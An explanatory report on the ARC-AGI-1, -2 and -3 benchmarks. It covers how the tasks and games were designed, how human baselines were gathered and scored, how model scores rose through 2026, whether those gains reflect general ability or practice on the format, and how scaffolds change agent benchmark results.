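François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. A task typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the rule might be that objects fall down. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the tasks assume that the solver knows that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, can count, and understands some basic geometry. The tasks require no language and no facts about the world.

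ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks and two hidden sets of 100. One of the hidden sets, the private set, stayed the same through four competitions. Entrants received an estimated 10,000 scores on it and could learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score. Many tasks could also be solved by brute force. Entries in the 2020 competition together solved 49% of the private set, mostly by searching through large numbers of simple programs.

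ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one task. In one example, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. The benchmark has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. The designers divided the tasks so that average human success differed by at most one percentage point between the public and hidden test sets.

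ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with games in 2026. One of them, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, and players have to work out what the guards do and how to win. Unlike a static puzzle, which presents all the evidence at once, a game also tests how well the player looks for evidence. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

The designers also checked that the games differed enough from each other. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Random moves were not supposed to solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, though the designers allowed exceptions for the easy first levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries. The hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones,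 so practice on the public games should help less with them.

### Who took the tests

For years, the only official human result on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public tasks. Most participants received five tasks, with three attempts at each. Participants averaged 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the harder evaluation tasks. Counting only first attempts, the evaluation average was 47.8%.

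About a quarter of the people assigned evaluation tasks did not finish them all. The average score would have been 55.9% if they had failed every task they left unfinished, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in supervised 90-minute sessions. Participants' success had no clear relationship with their occupation or their experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles. They received $115 to $150 plus $5 for each task they solved, or at least $77 an hour. LeGris and colleagues paid $10, with a possible $1 bonus, for a session that took about 29 minutes on the evaluation tasks, or roughly $21 an hour.

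The ARC Prize Foundation tested ARC-AGI-3 on members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed, and tried about nine games each. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the current level. Staff asked them to finish a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games, of which 135 are in the final benchmark. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

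Only a player's first run at a game counts, because the test is supposed to measure learning. In an earlier preview, ARC Prize used records from its website, but some players might have practised anonymously before logging in. The supervised sessions solved this problem. ARC Prize also excluded some participants who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones. This removed careless play, but it probably raised the human results.

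### What "100% solvable" means

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. This means that for each game, at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed all its levels. No one completed every game, since each person saw only a few. The foundation revised or dropped games that too few people completed, so the 100% figure follows from how it selected the games.

Most people can fail most of a benchmark's tasks even if at least one or two people solved each task. If each person had a 30% chance of solving any given task, about 97% of the tasks would have at least one solver in a group of ten. A task that only 20% of people can solve would still have a 62% chance of meeting a requirement that at least two people in ten solve it.

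The two measures can differ widely, as the results for the 25 public games show. ARC Prize lists 342 plays of these games, and players completed the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players of r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35 and two of 12 completed sp80. *ARC-AGI-3* says the hidden games are much harder for both people and models, so their completion rate among people was probably below 42%.

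Human averages on ARC-AGI-2 range from 60% to 75%. People solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids from tasks the designers later rejected. On the final benchmark, they succeeded in 66% of all attempts, or 75% if each task counts equally. The gap between these last two figures implies that more people attempted the harder tasks. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the foundation's website gives an average of 60%, but it is unclear which tasks this covers.

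| Puzzles | People tested | Average result | Tasks solved by someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 946 online workers, three attempts per task | 64.2% of tasks | 98.8%, by at least one person |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 people in supervised sessions | 66% of attempted test grids | 100%, by at least two people |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Visitors to a testing centre, 342 plays | 42% of plays completed the game | 100%, by at least two people |

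None of these averages is an ARC-AGI-3 score, because that score also depends on the number of moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The page does not explain the calculation, and OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because its own model scored 38.3% on those games in its preferred set-up.

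The published results allow a rough check because they list how many levels the ten best players of each game completed. If all players had earned full credit for every level they finished, the average score would have been between 59% and 64%. This is a range because the results don't list the levels completed by players outside the top ten. An average of 48% is therefore plausible, and the difference would come from people taking more moves than the reference player.

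### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

Let h be the number of actions a human reference player took on a level, and a the number the model took. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the score for a completed level was

level score = min(1, h / a)²

and an unfinished level scored zero. The reference was the second-best result among ten first-time players. If that person took 10 actions and the model took 20, the model scored (10/20)², or 25%. A model that took 100 actions scored 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score.

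Without the squaring, a model that took twice as many actions as the reference player would score 50%. The designers thought this too generous to systems that find the solution by trying many moves. For the official leaderboard, they also planned to stop a model once it had taken five times as many actions as the reference player, because full runs could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The 100-action run in the example would therefore have ended after 50 actions and scored zero for that level.

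Later levels count more towards a game's score, which is a weighted average of its level scores. In a five-level game, the weights rise by one per level, from 1 to 5. A model that completes the first four levels perfectly and fails the last one scores 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

### The April 2026 rescoring

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records two scoring changes on 14 April. The reference on each level changed from the second-best player to the median player, and the maximum level score rose from 100% to 115%. The April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the new reference in one section but still gives the old formula in another.

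ARC Prize gave two reasons. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest moves, so a strict reference partly rewarded luck. Second, players who easily beat the reference on most levels still scored below 100% overall if they did slightly worse than it on one.

The median covers only people who completed the level. When that number is even, the scorer uses the slower of the middle two. The median player is therefore also the second-best on any level that only two or three people completed. On the last level of bp35, for example, only two people finished, and the reference is still the slower of them.

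Suppose five people complete a level in 30, 40, 50, 80 and 100 actions. Under the new rules, the reference rises from 40 actions to 50, and a model that takes 80 scores 39% instead of 25%. The five people's average score rises from 61% to 79%. ARC Prize reports that the new rules raised both human and model scores by only 0.5 points. That is plausible for models that could complete hardly any levels, but surprising for people unless their action counts were very close together. ARC Prize does not show how it calculated the figure.

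The documentation describes the new maximum as 1.15 times the human baseline, which leaves unclear whether the limit applies before or after squaring. *VISTA* (2026), a paper that uses the official scorer, gives the formula as

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

so a model reaches the maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the reference. Extra credit on some levels can make up for weaker play on others, but the game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A score of 100% still requires finishing every level.

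A model can now score 100% without matching the median player's efficiency on every level. In a five-level game, a model with the maximum score on the first four levels can take almost 20% more actions than the median player on the last level and still score 100%. ARC Prize says that a model with 100% has matched or beaten the median player's efficiency on every level, but this was only guaranteed under the old formula, which used a stricter reference.

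### Average people or good players?

"Human" scores on leaderboards can refer to very different groups. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested 517 people online on its benchmark AutumnBench, a set of small interactive worlds, with 20 attempts at each problem. Its "human" score uses the 80th percentile on each problem, which lies between the average and the best result, because the researchers thought that low scores often reflected a lack of effort. Different people may supply the 80th percentile on different problems, so perhaps no participant performed at that level throughout.

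The same concern about effort applies to the ARC-AGI studies. Among the participants whom LeGris and colleagues gave evaluation tasks, 33.8% solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. On ARC-AGI-3, unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes out of the 20 allowed, so many people probably gave up early. Giving up could be sensible when another game offered a new chance to earn $5.

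LeGris and colleagues therefore distinguish competence, meaning whether people can solve a task at all, from average performance, which depends on pay, time pressure and who takes part. A developer checking whether a puzzle is fair needs evidence of competence, and a single solver is enough to show that it can be solved. Judging whether a model would do better than a typical person requires the average. The foundation's claim that every game is solvable addresses competence but gives little information about average performance.

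The best argument for a strict reference is that if many people stop trying, their average is a poor measure of how quickly a person can learn a game, and a model could beat it without learning well. The launch rule excluded the best player to guard against flukes but still set a demanding standard. That standard may even have been too easy to beat, because the bonus rewarded people for completing games and not for using few moves. Some people nevertheless restarted levels to find a shorter solution.

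The forum writer momom2 objects that the foundation requires only two successes in ten, then sets the 100% reference using only the successful players. Someone who failed a game has no effect on the reference for the levels they did not complete. The median player who completed a late level may therefore be much better than the median person who started the game, and late levels carry the most weight. The launch rule was even stricter, because a player had to match the second-best result on every level to score 100%, and different people could have set those results.

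The objection is correct about what the reference represents, but the reference is still useful as long as it isn't treated as the score of an average person. "Median player who completed the level" is a clear standard, and a model that meets it has learned the game about as efficiently as a successful beginner. At launch, the foundation presented 100% for humans next to scores below 1% for the leading models, but as The Decoder pointed out, the two figures were not on the same scale. OpenAI's estimate of 48% is a better guide to how an average tester would have scored. It covers only the public games and would probably have been lower under the launch rules, but the gap between average testers and the leading models was still very large.

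*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, could prevent some of this confusion. It asks developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to justify using a human figure that is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score. The foundation explained its choice of reference player, but its comparison at launch combined two different measures.

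The foundation gave people and models the same information about the games, but differences in resources are harder to remove. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. Some models can write notes, and some set-ups let them run programs. People, however, have a lifetime of experience with objects and games, and they see a moving picture, whereas a model may receive the grid as text.

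*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a paper on language tests, recommends publishing each person's answers so that others can calculate the average, best and worst results. ARC Prize has done this for the 25 public games by releasing step-by-step records of all 342 plays, which made OpenAI's estimate possible. It has not released records for the 55 semi-private games that its leaderboard uses, because they would reveal the games. It could publish the average human score on those games without revealing anything about how to solve them, and readers would know what score a model needs to beat the average tester.

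## How models' scores on those puzzles changed

On each version of ARC-AGI, the best systems started far behind people and later caught up, faster each time. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 was 33% in mid-2024, almost five years after the benchmark came out. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

Most of the scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize (2024) and ARC Prize (2025) reviewed those years' contests, and the foundation's *Results* lists models from June 2026 onwards. The foundation also commented on single models in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a press account, is the source for the 2026 contest and the latest ARC-AGI-3 score.

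The ARC-AGI-3 scores for commercial models are from the Standard harness, ARC Prize's common scaffold, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Scores are higher with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses a company's own features for preserving reasoning. ARC Prize's results table seems to mix scores from the two harnesses. In the contest, teams submit systems that run offline on the private tasks.

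| Benchmark | Date | Score | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024 | 33% | Best before the 2024 contest | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | 55.5% | Best after the 2024 contest | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2026 | 98.5% | Claude Fable 5 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | Leading model | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | 37.6% | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC Prize |
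| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% | GPT-5.6 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Sept 2026 | 95.0% | GPT-6 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Nov 2026 | 95.8% | GPT-6.2 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest | 2025 | 24.03% | NVARC | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest | 2026 | 91.25% | Fields Model | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-3 | June 2026 | 1.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC Prize |
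| ARC-AGI-3 | 9 July 2026 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 24 July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sept 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Dec 2026 | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3, contest | 2026 | 72.56% | Tufa Labs | Faisal |

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer separate the best models. In ARC Prize's table, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share the top ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5%. Ten models are unlikely to get the same score by chance, so they probably all miss the same one or two of the 100 hidden tasks, which may be very hard or faulty. On ARC-AGI-2, the top six scores lie between 93.3% and 95.8%. A score of 95% on 120 tasks has a standard error of two points, so the order of those six models means little.

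Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose faster than on most exams. They went from 3.0% to 95.0% in 16 months, which by the normal-curve formula for exam scores implies about a year between 10% and 90%. Most of the exams took two and a half to three years. As with the exams, the rise may have been fast simply because the puzzles were unusually similar in difficulty.

On ARC-AGI-3, the scoring rule makes progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a six-level game, using twice as many actions as the reference player. Those levels carry 6/21 of the weight, and the model receives a quarter of the credit for them, so it scores 7%. A better model completes five levels with 1.25 times the reference player's actions. Those levels carry 15/21 of the weight, and it receives 64% of the credit, so it scores 46%. The better model completes two thirds more levels, but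 its score is more than six times as high.

The July scores are also hard to compare with each other. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. The model's score of 7.8% therefore probably understates its ability, and the set-up may explain some of the jump to 30.2% two weeks later.

### How the systems changed

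An ordinary language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while it answers, so it has to tackle a new rule with what it learned in training. Test-time training instead adjusts the weights for each task. The system makes variants of the task's example pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains the model to predict one pair's output from the other pairs. The adjusted model then attempts the test grid.

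NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, built on this method and added large amounts of artificial training data, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The runner-up, which scored 16.53%, used a model that accounts for the grid's two dimensions and repeatedly revises its answer.

Commercial models improved mainly through reasoning. A reasoning model can propose a rule, compare it with the examples and try another before it answers. More reasoning still helps. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. But with reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, about twice its low-effort score. A model without hidden reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible notes, which are all it can keep between moves in this harness.

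A refinement loop runs a similar cycle of proposing and checking in software around the model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system by the company Poetiq in which a model writes a program to solve the puzzle, and the system runs the program, fixes errors and combines several independent attempts. ARC puzzles suit this method because each program can be checked against the puzzle's examples, and a program that fails to reproduce them is wrong.

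In December 2025, Poetiq's software loop around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at $30 per task. The best model without a loop, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% without a loop, so the loop's advantage on these puzzles was temporary. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects the best ideas from scaffolds to end up in the models themselves, as happened with prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

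Contest entries have to be much cheaper to run. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Tufa Labs, which later won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, was leading at the end of June with a system called The Duck. The Duck uses an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, which plays by writing and running short Python programs.

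ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team found hand-made tools hurt the model's results, and that it credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images of the board. The third-place entry included software for generating several possible moves and choosing between them, but its best run had that software turned off.

### What went wrong in 160 runs

A score below 1% gives little idea of why a model fails. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, first run by run and then across games. A person checked the findings.

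Most often, a model identified what an action did but did not work out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key pour or dip the paint. It never worked out how to use the two actions together, and it scored 0% on the game.

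The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for the ball game Breakout. Once a model made such a guess from a visual resemblance, it wasted actions testing things that only made sense in the other game.

A model could complete a level with a wrong account of its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model kept clicking targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

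Both models scored close to zero, but they approached the puzzles differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, right or wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to mention the correct one, but less likely to turn it into a plan. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but then kept comparing the game to Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

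ARC Prize does not report how many runs showed each failure or how often human reviewers overruled the AI agents. GPT-5.5 also returned no reasoning in the official test, so the researchers reran it in a mode that prompted it to explain its reasoning, and it may have played differently in that mode. The analysis still shows that a better model would have to turn observations into rules and use those rules to plan.

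Later models did more of this. ARC Prize noted that Opus 4.8 treated the games as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures, though Opus 4.8 still committed to a wrong sub-goal. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Researchers had not seen a model do this before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

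GPT-6 Astra went further and built what ARC Prize calls symbolic world models, which describe a game's objects and rules in compact notation so that the model can predict a move's effect before making it. One of Astra's notes in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two mechanisms identified by colour number.

In another scaffold, which let it run code, Astra wrote separate programs for the maze, the combat rules and the moving patrols in tu93, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. The notation fits the account of why earlier models failed, but ARC Prize has not tested how much it contributes, for example by forbidding such notes and measuring the score again.

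### General ability or practice on the format?

Models may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules of any kind. Developers may also have trained them on so many ARC-like puzzles that the format is now familiar. Both could be true, and much of the evidence fits either explanation.

Models probably did not earn their scores by recalling the exact tasks, because the test tasks are hidden. The contest protects best against recall, since its private tasks never reach a company's servers. For commercial models, comparing public and semi-private scores gives a rough check. At maximum effort, Opus 5 solved about 95% of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and 90.4% of the semi-private ones. The designers had closely matched the two sets for human difficulty, so recall may have helped a little on the public tasks. But the gap of about five points is less than two standard errors and could be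 due to chance.

ARC Prize recognises that hiding the tasks does not prevent training on their format. Astra's efficiency seems at first to be better evidence of general ability. In ARC Prize's tests with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A typical successful player would beat the median on only about half of the levels. Astra must therefore have worked out the rules with very little trial and error, so it cannot have relied on brute-force search.

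But practice on similar games would also reduce the number of actions a model needs. A model that has played thousands of them can predict which objects are worth clicking and what the goal is likely to be, so it can skip much of the exploration. People benefit from their experience with games in the same way. The human testers also had little reason to save moves, which made their median easier to beat.

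There is direct evidence that some models have learned the ARC format. Evaluators give models the older puzzles as grids of digits. The colours are only a convention for showing the puzzles to people, with 3 shown as green, for example. *ARC Prize 2025 Refinement Loops Drive AI Reasoning Progress* (2025), a short summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that models used the correct colours for the digits although the prompt had not mentioned colours. The models could hardly have guessed the mapping, so they must have seen ARC material in training. This does not show that they had seen hidden tasks, or that the training raised their scores.

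Developers also had reasons to train on such puzzles. By late 2024, ARC Prize had heard from several large companies that had started internal efforts to solve ARC-AGI, and it knew of at least seven start-ups that had shifted their focus to the benchmark. A year later, all four major American developers were reporting ARC-AGI scores for their new models.

Specialised systems can solve many ARC puzzles through practice on the format, without general knowledge. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks after a little over four hours on one chip, but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another tiny model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard.

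Some of the puzzles can be solved without a trained model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a neural network. It searches for short rules, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 and a moderate one on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore possible without anything like general intelligence, though large commercial models may have reached their scores in a different way.

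Many models that do well on the grid puzzles do poorly on the games, which suggests that their puzzle scores don't reflect a broad ability to learn new rules. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a model by Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, above the human average, but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests in October 2026. The games' harsh scoring exaggerates the contrast, and the games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles do not. Still, whatever these models learned from the puzzles has helped them little with the games.

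### Opus 5 on a private set of games

A benchmark that developers have not been able to target is a better test of the two explanations. One example is Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Anthropic's Fable models scored about 20%.

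Opus 5's results on individual games also seemed to reflect practice. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning argued that training on data from the genre would produce this pattern, though his benchmark cannot identify the data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that a weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

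Comparing the sizes of the two gains is risky because ARC-AGI-3's scoring turns moderate improvements in play into large score increases. A suite that gave credit for each level completed would have shown a smaller gain for the same improvement. The tie with Fable 5 is harder to explain by scoring, since Opus 5 was clearly ahead of the Fable models on ARC-AGI-3. The tie suggests that part of that lead was specific to the benchmark.

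The Decoder adds that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. That is true of the final version, but ARC Prize had shown a preview in summer 2025, so developers of earlier models could also have prepared for this kind of game.

Practice on the format very probably contributed to the rise, and general improvement probably did too. The broader gains on Witness are the best evidence for general improvement, because developers could not train on those games. How much each contributed is unknown. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and testing both on hidden games, but none has published such an experiment.

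The benchmark's makers have also become more careful about what a high score means. When the best models still scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's results, his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The two statements are compatible, because a test can measure progress towards AGI without being able to show that AGI has been reached. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

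### How long people stay ahead

When an ARC benchmark launches, people outscore models partly because of how the designers choose the tasks. ARC Prize (2025) says it looks for tasks that are relatively easy for people and hard or impossible for AI, and AI Engineer (2025) describes the same strategy in a summary of a talk by Kamradt. The human lead shows that such tasks still exist, but not how common they are. Designers could also easily fill a benchmark with tasks that are easy for models and hard for people.

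People kept their lead for longer on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2. Online workers tested by LeGris and colleagues averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, while the best score at the end of the 2024 contest, five years after the benchmark's release, was 55.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the highest estimate of the human average is 75%. The best verified system was at 54% in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% the following June, so people led for between nine and 15 months.

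Average people kept their lead over models on ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, and the best model passed that score between July and September 2026, even with the Standard harness. The hidden games are harder for people too, so the average tester would probably score lower on them, and models may have caught up earlier. A score of 100% is a stricter standard that represents an efficient and successful player. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 was still almost 19 points below it with the Standard harness.

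The gap between human and model scores has reopened with each new test and then closed sooner. Three tests from one group of designers are weak evidence of a trend, and the conditions also differed. Developers paid little attention to ARC-AGI-1 for years, but they were already competing on the series when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. The gap could therefore have closed sooner because of greater effort on these benchmarks as well as better models.

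The gap has also closed for only a few companies' models. In ARC Prize's table, only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have scored above 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, tested in October, scored 2.82%. An average person would beat all of the models at or below 10.05% at the games. Tufa Labs' 72.56% in the contest suggests that openly available models can do far better with suitable software, though a system built for one contest has an advantage on that contest's games.

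ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will concern the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not only the application of known ones. ARC Prize also says it is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI system can improve itself.

Such a test may not fit the rule that tasks should be easy for people. Almost anyone can learn at least the first levels of a small video game in 20 minutes, but few people can produce a new idea on demand. To keep the rule, the foundation would have to find a kind of invention that ordinary visitors to a testing centre can manage and leading models cannot. If it instead used the work of exceptional people as the standard, a low score at launch would no longer show that models lack an ability most people have.

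## Experiments that change only the scaffold

Tufa Labs' contest entry on ARC-AGI-3 differed from an ordinary test in many ways, so its high score can't show how much the scaffold contributed. To measure that, researchers have to keep the model and tasks the same and change only the scaffold. They have mostly done this with tests of programming, web research and customer service.

### How a scaffold can make a capable model fail

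Suppose an online shop refunds too much tax when a customer returns part of an order. A model has to repair the shop's code, which has 1,200 files, and hidden tests then check the repair. The fault is on line 900 of one file, and the model would recognise it at once if it read that line. Whether it reads the line, and whether its repair passes the tests, depends on the scaffold.

Context is the text the model receives at each step. If the scaffold shows only the first 500 lines of a file without indicating that there are more, the model will look for the fault elsewhere. If the scaffold marks where it cut off the file, the model can request the rest.

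Tools determine what the model can do. A search tool lets it find every mention of refunds in one step instead of opening files and guessing. If the editing tool accepts only complete files, the model has to retype 2,000 lines to change one, and a mistake in any of them can break something else. Sometimes fewer tools work better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a report by the web company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut the number of tools from 15 to two.

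A scaffold parses the model's text into an action, and some scaffolds accept only one command per message. If the model sends an edit and a test command together, such a scaffold may run only the edit or reject both. If the scaffold doesn't explain why, the model may repeat the same message until it runs out of steps.

Retries matter when something fails for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose the tests need a package from a server that is briefly down. A scaffold that retries the download keeps the error from reaching the model. Without a retry, the model may treat the error as a fault in the shop's code and change code that worked.

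Memory becomes a problem when the history no longer fits into the model's input. The original complaint may have said that refunds to gift cards follow a different rule. If the scaffold deletes the oldest messages first, the model loses that rule and its repair breaks gift card refunds. A summary of the history would help only if it included that rule.

Stopping rules apply when the model signals that it has finished. One scaffold submits the repair immediately, while another first runs the shop's own tests and shows the model any failures so it can correct the repair. The budget limits the number of steps, the time and the amount of text. A run that needs 60 steps fails under a limit of 50, even if every step is sensible.

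Public logs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, show some of these effects. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% with a scaffold called Terminus 2 and 76.4% with Meta-Harness, a scaffold found by automated search. The share of runs that hit the time limit fell from 18.2% to 7.9%. Even if all the runs that no longer timed out had succeeded, that would explain only about 10 of the 13.5 points gained, so Meta-Harness must have helped in other ways too.

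A scaffold can also handle so much of a task that the score hardly depends on the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which a system collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On the published leaderboard, two leading models both scored 97.5, and a simple program with no language model scored 96.8.

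The researchers then gave these jobs to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. On the task with duplicate records, seven models had submitted identical data with the old scaffold. With the new scaffold, four of them still scored perfectly, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two scored zero.

GPT-4o failed because it requested page 0, although the numbering starts at 1. In 30 further runs, it succeeded in all 14 where it at some point tried a different page number and in none of the other 16. Those 16 runs would probably have succeeded too if the scaffold had fetched the pages itself.

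### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. GAIA is a benchmark whose questions require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The study used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each question.

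ReAct, the standard scaffold, lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one model has three roles, dividing the task into parts, carrying them out, and reviewing progress. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then follows it in a fresh prompt. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

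| Model | Level 1, crashed runs excluded | Level 2, crashed runs excluded | Level 2, crashed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

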